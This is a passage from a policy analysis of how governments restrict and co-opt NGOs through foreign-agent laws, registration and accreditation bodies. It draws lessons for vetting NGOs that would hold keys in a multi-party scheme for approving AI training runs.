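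The Centre for Policy Research, a well-known think tank in Delhi, lost its certificate in January 2024. It said the ministry had treated the policy reports on its website as current affairs programming, which foreign money may not support. An expert keyholder would publish similar reports, and its government could use the same argument.

A bill introduced on 25 March 2026 would give the government more control over what such organisations own. It would let a designated authority take over their assets, and it would also shorten prison terms (Hindustan Times, *FCRA amendments*, 2026). Parliament had not passed it by 11 August. Critics worry most about property that an NGO bought with a mixture of Indian and foreign money (Kuruvilla, *FCRA Bill 2026*, 2026). The authority could eventually sell it and pay the proceeds into the government's main account. A keyholder's assets include its computers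 and the device that stores its private key.

The government argues that the bill closes gaps in the existing law and ensures that organisations spend foreign money only on permitted purposes, as Kuruvilla explains in a companion article. The Week's *Will FCRA Amendment cripple foreign-funded charities in India?* (2026) contrasts this argument with the fears of charities that treat leprosy, protect wildlife and support tribal communities, which think the bill would give officials too much discretion.

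### El Salvador: a tax and a yearly favour

El Salvador's foreign-agent law took effect in June 2025. According to a notice from the finance ministry, Ministerio de Hacienda (2025), it applies to anyone whose activities respond to the interests of a foreign person or who gets money from one "directly or indirectly". They must register and pay a 30 per cent tax on what they receive, so a foreign donor must give about $1.43 million for an NGO to have $1 million to spend. EU SEE's *Enabling Environment Snapshot* (2026), from an EU-backed project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports that fines run from $150,000 to $200,000 and that officials can suspend or revoke an organisation's legal personality.

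The registry can exempt an organisation from the 30 per cent tax, but WOLA's *El Salvador new foreign agents law threatens rights and freedoms* (2025) objects that the law gives no clear criteria for this. An exemption lasts one year, according to Chambers' *Foreign agents in El Salvador should review the validity of their tax*, so an NGO depends on officials' goodwill each year. For an NGO that receives $1 million a year from abroad, the exemption is worth $300,000. A key body should count such an exemption as government support, because a funding test that counted only grants would miss the government's power to take that money away.

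Acción Ciudadana, which monitors government institutions, chose to register. El Salvador Now's *Acción Ciudadana joins foreign agent registry, will be taxed on donations* (2025) notes that the group had reported on the ruling party's refusal to name its funders. Cristosal, a leading human rights group, instead moved abroad in July 2025 after the authorities had jailed the head of its anti-corruption unit. The journalists' association followed that autumn. It had counted 43 journalists who fled between March and June, according to Associated Press' *Journalism association to leave El Salvador over government pressure* (2025). An abortion rights group dissolved itself in February 2026, and a Catholic community organisation closed in March.

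Nobody has published a full count of closures. El Salvador had 4,484 registered associations and foundations in 2021, according to ICNL's *El Salvador*, and the known closures are a tiny fraction of that. But the closed organisations include some of those most willing to confront the government, which are the kind a key body would want.

### Nicaragua: no registration at all

Nicaragua's government has cancelled the registrations of more than 5,000 organisations since 2018, including 1,500 on a single day in August 2024. Officials usually cited missing financial reports, but many organisations said the ministry had refused to accept their paperwork. The government has outlawed more than 1,300 religious orders and confiscated dozens of their properties, according to La Nación's *Organizaciones denuncian ante la CIDH persecución religiosa en Nicaragua*.

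Appealing is also becoming harder. In July 2026 a UN expert said the Nicaraguan government had stripped many lawyers of their licences (ABC News, *Nicaragua strips lawyers from practicing in ongoing crackdown on dissent*, 2026).

Nicaragua's government announced in August 2024 that the remaining NGOs could work only in "partnership alliances" with the state. A key body that accepted only registered Nicaraguan NGOs would be choosing among organisations that had agreed to work with the government.

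### Why democracies keep registers too

It is still reasonable to ask who is paying. In December 2022 Belgian police investigating corruption in the European Parliament seized about €1.5 million in cash. The case centred on Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member of the parliament who ran a Brussels NGO called Fight Impunity. Prosecutors suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid to influence the parliament's decisions, which both countries denied. Panzeri later admitted his part under a deal with prosecutors. In 2024 American prosecutors accused two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT of secretly sending almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos. Some of the commentators in the videos said they had not known where the money came from.

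Secret funding like this works because the audience thinks the speaker is independent. An NGO's good reputation makes it more useful to a foreign government, so honest NGOs have a strong interest in exposing fake ones. A register does not stop anyone from speaking or taking money; people can read the entry and make up their own minds. A state can also demand bank records and use intelligence that no journalist or key body could get. If a foreign government were secretly funding an applicant for a key, a well-run national register might be the only place where this came out.

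Besides the United States, Australia has had a register since 2018 and the United Kingdom since July 2025. Both schemes mainly concern foreign governments and bodies close to them. A British charity with a grant from a Swedish foundation does not have to register, because the political part of the British scheme covers only people whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics. A stricter part covers almost any activity directed by certain governments, which at its launch were Russia and Iran.

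Australia's law also covers foreign political organisations, so even a narrow law can apply to cooperation between private groups in two friendly democracies. LibertyWorks, a think tank, held a conservative conference in Sydney with the American Conservative Union, a private campaign group. Officials demanded documents about the arrangement. LibertyWorks refused and sued, and in 2021 the High Court upheld the relevant rules by five judges to two.

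### What makes someone an agent under American law

Georgia's government says its 2025 act is an exact translation of the American one, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Civic space continues to deteriorate as repressive new laws enforced* (2026). The maximum penalties do match, including a fine of 10,000 in each country's own currency.

On paper, the American Foreign Agents Registration Act differs from Georgia's 20 per cent law because money alone does not make someone an agent. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, by a Washington law firm, explains that two things must be true:

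1. The person acts in the United States at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal, or of an intermediary that a foreign principal largely finances or controls.
2. The person does one of several listed things for that principal, such as political activity, public relations, raising or distributing money, or representing it before US officials.

Suppose a Swedish foundation provides a quarter of a group's budget to support the group's own programme. Georgia's 2024 law would label the group because of that funding. The grant alone would not make the group a foreign agent in the United States, but it might have to register if the foundation asked it to campaign for a particular bill.

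The word "request" in America's Foreign Agents Registration Act worries critics, including ICNL, which works on non-profit law around the world. An American court ruled in 1982 that it means something between a command and a plea, which is hard to apply to an email from a partner organisation. A foreign principal can be any foreign government, company, charity or individual. "Political activities" include trying to influence any section of the American public on policy, and even promoting tourism. So an American NGO that published a report because a Kenyan charity asked for it could in theory be the charity's agent. In 2018 Republican members of Congress used the act to question American environmental groups about their work in China.

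American courts and exemptions have limited the damage. One court held that shared staff, shared offices and similar opinions were not enough to make one group another's agent. Some academic, religious and scientific work is exempt, and groups acting for a private foreign body can often register as ordinary lobbyists instead. Georgian NGOs cannot expect the same restraint from their courts. Within weeks of Georgia's act taking effect, the courts had approved almost identical orders for eight prominent organisations to hand over their records. By December 2025 only 12 agents had registered in Georgia. The European Court of Human Rights has begun to examine the act.

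### Pressure on American nonprofits

Governments can also act against NGOs in countries with strong courts, such as the United States. In November 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 184 for a bill that would have let the treasury secretary remove the tax exemption of nonprofits he or she judged to support terrorism. It did not become law. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on political violence, in which he told investigators to look at the funders of groups involved in it and at NGOs with foreign ties that broke the foreign agents act. The same month *The New York Times* reported that a senior Justice Department official had asked several prosecutors' offices to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network of grant-makers. The foundations denied any wrongdoing.

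The administration has a fair point that a tax-exempt organisation should not pay for violence. Critics reply that prosecutors could already charge anyone who did, and that naming a funder before finding a crime looks like punishing an opponent. Earlier in 2025 the Justice Department had told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agents act only in cases resembling traditional espionage. The law did not change between these instructions, so an NGO's legal risk depended on what the administration wanted.

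American sanctions matter even more for keyholders, because they reach organisations in other countries. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis. Americans need government permission to do business with a sanctioned organisation. If a keyholder were sanctioned, an American AI developer might need a licence before sending it a request or the safety tests. Until the licence came, the keyholder's lack of response would count as a refusal.

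### Which organisations survive a crackdown

In 2009, Ethiopia passed a law that barred NGOs with more than 10 per cent foreign funding from human rights, democracy and similar work. The case study *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which had existed mainly to collect grants. The survivors had generally changed how they described themselves or moved to permitted work. According to Amnesty International, the country's oldest human rights group had to close nine of its twelve offices. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019.

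Because both kinds of organisation disappeared, a government's register is hard to use as evidence. An Ethiopian NGO missing from the register in 2012 might have been a fraud or an effective watchdog, and one still listed might have survived by giving up the work that once made it independent.

Governments also have a reason to prefer legal and administrative restrictions to violence. *The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry 2022) assembled data on the use of both against NGOs in all countries from 1990 to 2013. Chaudhry argues that governments use violence in response to immediate threats, such as mass protests, but that it can cost them legitimacy and provoke more opposition. For slower threats, such as NGOs that could affect the next election, they tend to use registration rules and funding limits. An NGO with a key would be a slow, lasting obstacle, so if she is right, its government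 would be more likely to use these restrictions than violence. A key body would therefore need to watch for administrative pressure as well as arrests.

Foreign critics may not raise the alarm either. In *Silencing Their Critics*, Smidt, Perera and colleagues (2021) used data from many countries and a closer study of Egypt to test whether restrictions reduce public criticism by international NGOs, which rely on local groups for information. Criticism rose when governments imposed only a few types of restriction, probably because local groups mobilised against them and found other ways to get information out. It fell once a government had imposed several types at once. So if complaints about a keyholder's country declined, the key body would have to find out whether conditions had improved or nobody was left to complain.

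A study of 134 countries by Dupuy and Prakash (2018) found that government-to-government aid fell by 32 per cent in the years after a country restricted foreign money for NGOs. This is a correlation, and donors may have cut aid partly because they disliked other things those governments were doing.

### How a rule of good standing would import all this

Good standing means being lawfully registered, and not sanctioned, in the country where an organisation is based. A key body could check this in an afternoon, and requiring it would screen out invented organisations and those a court has closed for fraud. But the requirement would also let each government decide which of its NGOs may hold keys.

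Suppose a government holds one of seven keys under a 5-of-7 rule, and two NGO keyholders are registered in its capital. If it cancels both registrations, the rule of good standing removes both NGOs. The government can then block every request by refusing to sign, because only four other keyholders remain. It can do this without bribing anyone or breaking the key system's rules. If the key body replaces the two NGOs with others registered in the same country, the government may also gain two friendly signatures.

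The official record would also mislead in different ways from country to country.

| Country | What an examiner might find about an independent group | What the record would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | It is breaking the law by not registering | Whether it refused on principle |
| India | It is a lawful organisation with no licence for foreign money | Whether it can still pay its staff |
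| El Salvador | It is a registered foreign agent with a tax exemption | What officials expect in return |
| Nicaragua | It does not exist | Whether its members are still working abroad |

An NGO with a clean record may also be under government pressure. In April 2026 Georgia's security service questioned Ucha Nanuashvili, who runs the Democracy Research Center, an NGO, because he had given information about human rights to an international expert. Officials made him sign an agreement not to discuss the details. If the same happened to a keyholder, the key body would still see an organisation in perfect standing and might never learn what the officials had asked for.

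So the key body cannot decide whether an NGO keeps its key from a government's register alone. It should ask why a registration was cancelled, and it needs another way to establish that the organisation is real and lawful.

### Registering in a second country

An NGO could register in two countries from the start. If Georgia dissolved it, it would still exist in Germany, with a bank account and the right to sign contracts. The eligibility rule must require only one valid registration, because requiring both would let either government disqualify the NGO.

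This protects the organisation better than its people. Georgia's grant rules already apply to organisations registered abroad if their work substantially concerns Georgia, and staff in Tbilisi can still go to prison. The remedy works only if the people who vote, the key and most of the money are outside the first government's reach, which not every small NGO can afford.

A fraudulent organisation could exploit this rule by registering wherever officials ask the fewest questions, renting an address and presenting the certificate as proof of independence. A government could do the same with its GONGO in a respected democracy. The key body should therefore treat the second registration as proof only that the organisation legally exists, and check its leaders and funding as thoroughly as if it had no second registration. It could also ask for two years of real work in the second country, so that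 no organisation could qualify by renting an address the week before applying.

### Recognising an organisation in exile

Some organisations have no second registration when their government closes them. The key body could still recognise such a group if the same people carried on its work from abroad, as Cristosal's staff have done.

A key body would have to tie each seat to an NGO's people rather than its legal name. In 2023 Nicaragua's parliament dissolved the country's Red Cross and created a replacement under the health ministry. If the original Red Cross had held a key, a rule that passed seats to legal successors would have given that key to the ministry.

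But following people invites impostors. After a chaotic closure, two former directors might each claim to lead the organisation, and one of them might work for the government that closed it. Someone who had never run an organisation could arrive with a story of persecution and some scanned documents, knowing that the home registry would not answer questions about them. The key body can make this harder by collecting a list of leaders, members and successors while the organisation is still safe, and storing it abroad. It would then recognise an exiled group only if most of the people on the list supported it.

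Moving abroad does not fully protect a group. EU SEE describes three cases in 2025 and 2026 in which the Salvadoran authorities used Interpol, which passes police requests between countries, against political targets abroad. The host countries' courts threw out all three. Exiled groups also need visas, offices and money, often from one host government. After a few years such a group may be unable to refuse that government, even if it is free of the one it fled, so it should face the usual funding and control tests again.

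### Reviewing the reasons for a sanction

The third remedy is to examine why a government acted against an NGO. If the NGO lost its registration because its treasurer stole money, it should lose its key too. If it lost its registration for criticising a minister, the key body should ignore the decision.

European governments have done something like this review. In October 2021 Israel designated six Palestinian NGOs, including Al-Haq, as terrorist organisations. Nine European countries, several of which funded the groups, asked for the evidence. In July 2022 they said jointly that they had received nothing substantial enough to change their policy and would continue to work with the six NGOs.

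The review is much harder when a government discloses neither its reasons nor its evidence. Georgian officials do not have to give detailed reasons for refusing a grant, and a security service may say its evidence is secret. If the key body ignores every unexplained sanction, it will sometimes protect an organisation that really is working for a foreign intelligence service, but if it accepts them, governments will stop giving reasons. Ignoring them is the better default, provided the key body then makes its own enquiries, because otherwise any government could remove an organisation from its seat without presenting evidence.

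A dishonest organisation will call any investigation of it political, and some will have quarrelled publicly with a minister to make the claim plausible. An NGO that the government hates may also have a treasurer who stole money. The key body should ask whether the conduct would disqualify any keyholder, whoever reported it, and whether the government punished similar organisations for the same thing. It also needs a deadline for its review, since a guilty NGO would gain from one that never ended.

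Someone has to hold the key during the review. Suspending the NGO would give its government the empty seat it may have wanted, while leaving it in place would let a possibly corrupt organisation keep voting. A substitute in another country, chosen before any dispute began, could sign until the review ends. A government might still attack a keyholder because it preferred the substitute, but the attack would bring in an unfamiliar organisation rather than leave the seat empty.

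A patient government could also use the review to make its own GONGO look independent. It could fine the organisation, call it a foreign agent on television and let the director move abroad. A sympathetic key body would then find that the sanction was real and imposed for bad reasons. Persecution is therefore a reason to disregard a government's verdict on an NGO, but should never count in favour of giving that NGO a key.

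## Who should decide which NGOs qualify?

Tracing donations, reviewing sanctions and recognising exiled leaders all take judgement, so whoever makes these decisions for the key body will have a lot of power over the NGO seats. A government whose GONGO would fail a careful examination could try to control who does the examining.

Existing organisations have left similar decisions to governments, NGOs, committees that hear objections, and institutions of the same kind as the applicant. None of these bodies grants anything as powerful as a key, but all of them have had to deal with states that try to get their own people admitted or keep critics out.

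### Governments: the UN's NGO Committee

Under paragraph 15 of ECOSOC's resolution, granting consultative status, withdrawing it, and interpreting the rules are "the prerogative of Member States". The 19-member Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations makes recommendations, and the Council's 54 members then decide.

The Committee usually meets twice a year. The chair reads out an applicant's name and asks if any member has a question. In one exchange recorded by UN Transcripts, Algeria asked an organisation for its 2024–2025 accounts, so the application had to wait for the answer. No member had a question about the next applicant, Action pour la paix et le développement, and the Committee recommended it about a minute later.

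An application goes through without delay only if none of the 19 members asks a question, much as a request under a 19-of-19 rule needs every keyholder to sign. Any member can delay an application by asking a question, waiting for the answer and then asking another. A member that wants to end the delay can call for a vote, but needs a majority to win it.

In January 2026 the UN NGO Committee had 618 applications to consider, 381 of them deferred from earlier sessions, according to ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process*. It recommended 62 per cent of the new applicants but only 17 per cent of the deferred ones. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* counts 647 questions at that session, almost half of them from China, India and Pakistan.

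ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* reports that at the next session, in May and June, the Committee recommended only 19 of 361 deferred applicants, or about 5 per cent, a record low. An organisation with average chances at both sessions would have had about a 22 per cent chance of being recommended during 2026 (1 − 0.83 × 0.95). Devex's *For many human rights NGOs, UN access remains out of reach* cites an older estimate that a human rights organisation had about half the chance of other applicants on any given day.

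ISHR campaigns to reform the Committee, but ISHR's count matches the Committee's own totals for the session, in a record from UN Transcripts (2026): 90 recommendations out of 463 applications. The Committee put off another 322, or 70 per cent. It put off a similar share early in 2024, 344 of 508 applications or 68 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 regular session* (2024).

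The Committee rarely refuses an application. At a later session that year it refused two and closed 45 because the organisations had not answered questions in time (United Nations, 2024). A state that wants to keep an organisation out has little reason to seek a refusal, which it would have to defend and which the Council could overturn, when it can easily ask another question instead. Two of the 49 organisations whose files the Committee closed in mid-2026 had answered questions for more than eight years before they stopped.

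Democracies also use questions to defer applications. By ISHR's count, the United States accounted for nearly half of the deferrals at the mid-2025 session, and China for almost a third. The United States asked no questions the following January.

Many of the questions would be sensible if a state asked them once. A key body would need to collect all its members' questions at the start, allow one round of follow-up, and then decide by a fixed date.

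### An appeal that took fifteen years

The International Dalit Solidarity Network, based in Denmark, campaigns against discrimination towards Dalits, the people at the bottom of South Asia's caste system. The Committee first considered its application in January 2008. Over the next 15 years it sent the network 105 written questions, including several repeats, according to ISHR's *ECOSOC*. CIVICUS Lens attributes the delay to persistent obstruction by India. A United Nations meeting record shows that in September 2022 India was still asking how the network chose its "ambassadors" and what they did.

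At that session the United States forced a vote on nine long-delayed applicants, including the network, and lost by ten votes to five. It then took the nine to the full Council, which admitted them that December by 24 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions. The Council had overruled the Committee in the same way for six other NGOs in July.

The Council's power to overrule the Committee is valuable, but these nine NGOs needed a powerful state to sponsor them and a majority willing to go against India, China and Russia. China also made a fair objection, reported in the United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members to Seven Subsidiary Bodies, Adopts Decisions*, that the proposal contained only the organisations' names. Council members therefore had too little information to judge the applicants. A key body's appeal panel should read the whole file, and an applicant should be able to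 appeal without needing a government to sponsor it.

### Two expulsions in five days

The Committee can also recommend withdrawing an organisation's status. On 26 January 2026 Algeria made allegations against two organisations with status. It said Il Cenacolo, an Italian organisation, did not appear on Italy's register of NGOs and made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, of selling passes to UN premises and speaking on subjects outside its expertise.

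On 30 January Algeria called on the Committee to withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French, and Switzerland, which had no vote, asked for time to translate it. Israel, Costa Rica and the United Kingdom also wanted a delay. The Committee voted 11 to 4 for both penalties, with one abstention and three members absent.

Selling UN passes would be a good reason to suspend any NGO, and Algeria may have had evidence of it, but the procedure was poor. The resolution requires the Committee to give an organisation written reasons for such a recommendation and a chance to respond. When the full Council considered the matter on 10 June, Switzerland said on behalf of 36 states that neither NGO had received clear written reasons and that the Committee had only a few hours to consider their answers.

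Algeria replied that four days was the standard time for an answer, that the Committee had broadcast its meetings, and that its members had seen evidence which observers such as Switzerland had not. It also said that none of the members who voted no had asked it for clarification during those four days. The Council could have rejected the recommendations, but UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026) records that it adopted both without objection before Algeria gave this defence. The 36 states had protested about the process, but no Council member asked for a vote on the result. Il Cenacolo must wait at least three years to reapply.

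Six weeks later the Council chose an Algerian as its president for the next year, by acclamation, according to UN Watch's *UN Elects Algeria President of Key Body Overseeing Human Rights* (2026). A president cannot expel an NGO single-handedly, but appealing to a body whose president comes from the government that accused you is uncomfortable.

Removals for missing paperwork cause much less argument. On the day it admitted the Dalit network, the Council withdrew the status of 168 organisations and suspended 205 more because they had not filed the activity reports that the UN requires every four years. An official can check whether a report arrived, so the penalty leaves little room for favouritism. A key body could automatically penalise NGOs that fail to file accounts or miss votes, although an NGO whose government had frozen its bank account might need more time to produce an audit.

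### How states capture the Committee

States can gain control of the Committee without bribing anyone, by standing for election. In April 2026, 20 states stood for the 19 seats in the 2027 to 2030 term. Four of the five regional groups put forward exactly as many candidates as they had seats, according to ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society*. Only the Eastern European group had more candidates than seats, and Belarus lost there with 23 votes, behind Estonia with 44 and Ukraine with 38.

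CIVICUS, an alliance of NGOs, rates conditions for civil society as "closed" or "repressed" in 13 of the 19 winning countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia, Cuba and Nicaragua. CIVICUS has its own interest in the matter, but the lack of competition is clear from the number of candidates.

States can also weaken the Committee by leaving the UN short of money. The Committee lost a day of meetings in January 2026 because of the UN's cash shortage, and the head of the small office that supports it warned that the office might eventually be unable to do its job. A body that decides which NGOs can hold keys would need funding that no keyholder could withhold.

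The Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs' *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026) publicises a letter in which the group and 125 other organisations ask for quicker and more open decisions. Maithili Pai of ISHR suggests online hearings, questions limited to the grounds in the resolution and, in the longer term, an independent expert body. She adds that any real reform needs the consent of the current members of the UN Committee on NGOs, many of whom like the system as it is. The founders of a key-holding body could avoid this problem by setting time limits for decisions before any members are appointed.

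The same UN resolution sets a time limit for deciding which NGOs can attend a UN conference. Once the states preparing the conference take up the staff's recommendations, they have 24 hours to decide. If they don't, the NGO gets interim accreditation. The same rule would be dangerous for choosing key holders, because a state could get its own government-organized NGO approved by stalling. If the body choosing key holders missed its deadline, the application should pass to a different panel.

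Governments know things that other judges would miss. In January 2026, after eight years of delay, the Committee recommended a Philippine group that investigates organised crime. Just afterwards, the Philippines said the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked. The home government is best placed to report this, but it could also revoke a critic's certificate. Paragraph 8 of the resolution reasonably addresses this by passing the home government's views to the NGO and letting it reply. A key body could likewise take evidence from governments without giving them a vote on organisations that may one day refuse their requests.

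### NGOs choosing their own representatives

If NGOs picked the NGO keyholders themselves, no government would have a formal say. Two international organisations already require civil society to choose its own representatives.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets rules for publishing what oil, gas and mining companies pay to governments. In each participating country, officials, companies and civil society groups oversee the work together. The EITI's standard gives each of the three groups the right to appoint its own representatives, free from any suggestion of coercion. The civil society representatives must also be independent of the government and the companies, both in policy and in their daily work. The EITI assesses each country periodically and can suspend one that breaks the rules.

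The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria uses a similar rule for the national committees that apply for its grants. Each non-governmental group on a committee, such as people living with one of the diseases, must choose its own representatives through a documented and transparent process that the group developed. The Fund checks this when a country applies, so a health minister who appoints the civil society representative puts the grant at risk.

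In both systems, someone outside the country checks the process and can impose a penalty that the government would want to avoid. A key body that let NGOs choose would also need such a check, and the obvious penalty would be to withhold the key until the NGOs had held a fair vote.

The rules do not define who belongs to civil society, so a government can interfere there. In China, grassroots AIDS groups disputed the selection of their representative on the Global Fund's national committee in 2006. They complained that the process was opaque and favoured organisations close to the state, and a second election followed. The right of NGOs to choose their representative protected the smaller groups only once they objected and had somewhere to take the objection.

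If each organisation has one vote in electing a keyholder, a government can win by registering new organisations. It could outvote 60 independent groups by registering 61 of its own, perhaps for no more than the cost of the paperwork. In Uzbekistan, where an estimated two-thirds of civil society organisations are government-organised, it would not need new ones. Limiting the vote to groups with several years of published work on AI would help, but someone would have to judge that work, and there would still be a dispute over who that should be.

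The electorate for an AI key would also be small, and many of its members might share a funder. If one foundation supported 40 of the 60 groups, it could influence the result without giving the winner any money. The key body would therefore have to trace the voters' funding as well, at least from their largest donors.

Another objection is that established organisations favour their allies. At the EITI's global conference in Lima in 2016, civil society delegates walked out of a meeting in a dispute over their nominees for the international board. Publish What You Pay, a worldwide coalition of NGOs, had run the selection. The EITI's outgoing chair, Clare Short, questioned the process and the coalition's dominance of it, while the coalition's supporters saw this as an attack on their right to choose. Both concerns were reasonable, because a coalition that organises a vote can shape the result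 through the timetable, the languages and the list of voters, and a chair who can reject the result takes the choice away from civil society.

Removing a bad representative can also be difficult, because the groups that elected it will see little of its confidential work and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Elections among NGOs are therefore useful for finding candidates, especially from countries that a small panel of experts would overlook, but they don't reliably show whether the winner is independent or knows enough.

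### Letting rivals object: the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and employment, has dealt for more than a century with states that send false representatives. Each member country sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the organisations "most representative" of those groups, if such organisations exist.

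A dispute in the Netherlands first tested this rule. The largest Dutch union federation had supplied the workers' delegate to the first two conferences, but in 1921 the labour minister nominated a candidate three other organisations had agreed on. The federation protested. The conference admitted the delegate but asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, for a legal opinion.

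The Court sided with the minister in July 1922. As United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders of the Permanent Court* (2012) explains, its reasoning had four steps:

1. The treaty speaks of the most representative organisations in the plural, so the largest one does not automatically win.
2. "Representative" has no fixed definition. The answer depends on the circumstances of each country, and the government has to work it out.
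3. An agreement with all the main organisations is the ideal, but it is often out of reach, so a government has to do its best to get the agreement that best ensures the representation of workers.
4. The three organisations together had more members than the federation, so the minister had met this duty.

The opinion gives a government a lot of freedom. Suppose a union critical of the government has 100,000 members and three friendly ones have 40,000 each. A minister could pass over the critical union by reaching an agreement with the other three, which have 120,000 members combined. This would be fair if the three were honest unions, as they were in the Dutch case, but if the government had set them up, their combined membership would make a fraudulent choice look fair.

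As a safeguard, the ILO lets others object to a government's choice of delegate. After the opinion, the ILO's director, Albert Thomas, stressed that the Court had not changed the powers of the Credentials Committee, which has one member each from the governments, the employers and the workers. A union that thinks its government has chosen the wrong delegate can send the committee an objection. The government can answer, and the committee reports to the conference. The delegate keeps the seat and the vote in the meantime, but the conference can then refuse to admit the delegate by a two-thirds vote.

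A two-thirds majority is hard to reach, and the conference has seldom refused anyone. During the 1920s the workers' group objected repeatedly to the Italian workers' delegate, who came from Mussolini's Fascist unions, and the conference let him in each time. Governments hold half the votes, and many do not want to set a precedent that others could use against them.

Belarus is the clearest current case. Its official workers' delegation in June 2026 came from the Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus, which the global union IndustriALL describes as government-controlled. Critics challenged the delegation before the Credentials Committee. Salidarnast, a Belarusian trade union site, reports that the committee has questioned the federation's mandate because it doubts that the federation is independent. At the 2026 conference, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) noted the federation's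 "strong dependence" on the authorities in its statement *ILC114*, and urged Belarus to choose delegates in agreement with genuine, independent organisations. In another statement, the EEAS treated the committee's findings as a further sign that the federation is not independent.

The procedure has created a record of the problem that other countries can cite, but a federation that its critics consider an arm of the state still fills the workers' seats. Belarus's Supreme Court dissolved the main independent union congress in 2022. An organisation can more easily pass a test of who is most representative when the government has shut down its competitors. A key body therefore should not reward an applicant for being the largest AI organisation in its country without checking what happened to the others.

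Objections also come from countries with many free unions. *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in the Communist Party weekly Peoples Democracy, reports that Indian union representatives complained to the committee in 2025 about the make-up of their country's workers' delegation. Some such complaints are just quarrels between rivals, and a body choosing key holders would get those too. It could filter them by asking each objector for evidence, such as a bank record or a letter of appointment, that bears on a specific test.

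The ILO committee works quickly because the conference lasts about two weeks. It can often decide from documents because it only has to settle who nominated whom. Algeria's timetable at the UN was also short, at four days, but an organisation that loses there can be out for years, whereas a union that loses at the ILO can object again at the next conference. A keyholder would need more than two weeks to answer an accusation that could end its term.

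Objections are most useful to a key body just before it admits an NGO. It could post the names of each finalist's leaders, large donors and founders for 30 days and invite anyone to correct the list. A former employee or a local journalist may already know that the chairman's "private foundation" belongs to a ministry, a fact that a foreign examiner could take months to discover. People in danger should be able to object confidentially, but the applicant must still learn the substance of the accusation and have time to reply.

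### Review by peers: national human rights institutions

Many countries have a national human rights institution, a public body that investigates complaints and advises the government. The state creates and funds it, so it is not an NGO, but it is supposed to criticise the state when necessary. Judging its independence is therefore similar to judging the independence of an NGO that takes government money, which a key body would have to do.

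The standard is the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. They call for a broad legal mandate, independence from government, a membership that reflects the variety of society, and enough money to work freely. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions grades its members against them, giving an A for full compliance and a B for partial compliance. An institution with an A can speak at the UN Human Rights Council in its own right and vote within the alliance, while one with a B lacks most of these privileges.

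A committee of four grades the institutions. Its members come from A-grade institutions, one from each of the alliance's four regions, and the UN human rights office supports its work. The committee reads each institution's founding law, budget and reports, and accepts information from NGOs. It reviews every A-grade institution every five years, and can start a special review sooner if a new law or leader causes concern.

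Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights lost its A rating while Viktor Orbán was in power. The committee had postponed a decision in October 2019 and asked for improvements. In June 2021 it recommended a B and gave the commissioner time to show that it still deserved an A. It confirmed the downgrade in March 2022, finding that the commissioner had not done enough on sensitive subjects, including the treatment of ethnic minorities, LGBT people, refugees and migrants, and independent media. It also wanted a more open process for choosing the commissioner.

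Fellow institutions acted when they could easily have ignored the problem, at a time when Hungary's other checks on government were under pressure. This is evidence that peer review can work even against an EU member state. But the process took almost two and a half years, and the commissioner kept its A status throughout. A keyholder that had fallen under a government's control could approve many training runs in that time.

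The committee judged the commissioner partly by its silence, and a key body should be careful about applying the same test to NGOs. A human rights institution has a legal duty to deal with abuses, so it fails at its job when it ignores them. An NGO has no duty to criticise its government in public. A keyholder's comparable failure would be in how it handles requests. If it signed 50 requests, each within an hour of receiving the file, or never asked a developer for more information, a reviewer could question whether it was doing the work without having to judge its opinions.

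Peers understand the job and can spot excuses that would fool an outsider. They can also be too lenient, because the institution under review today may sit on the committee that reviews them in five years. Their governments appoint and fund them, so a state could pressure a committee member. The committee has only four members, so influence over two could stall a downgrade.

Peer review would work badly for NGO keyholders at first, because there might be only three of them. Two government-organized NGOs (GONGOs) could vote to expel the third keyholder, and even three honest NGOs would soon know each other well and might hesitate to judge a colleague harshly. The key body could instead use reviewers who do similar work elsewhere, such as auditors, retired judges and people who have served as custodians of the internet's root key. It could bar these reviewers from applying for a seat for some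 years afterwards.

### Which judge for which decision

Several groups should share the decision, because each is suited to a different part of it. NGOs can find candidates that nobody else would think of. Trained examiners are better at tracing money and setting a knowledge test. People outside the system often have the evidence that exposes a fake NGO, so they need a way to object.

| Decision | Best judge | Likely time |
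|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | NGOs, by open vote or nomination | 3 months |
| Checking money, control and knowledge | Independent examiners | 4 months |
| Hearing objections to finalists | A separate panel that publishes its reasons | 2 months |
| Regular review of holders | Outside reviewers who know the work | 2 to 3 months, every two years |
| Removing a holder | The panel, with a right of appeal | 3 months |

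These times are estimates. The four months for examiners is based on 30 candidates who each need two weeks of work, which would take a team of four 15 weeks. Admission would take about nine months in total. That is slow, but the UN takes about a year even when nothing goes wrong. Its applicants must apply by 1 June to be considered the following January, and the Council did not act on the January 2026 recommendations until June.

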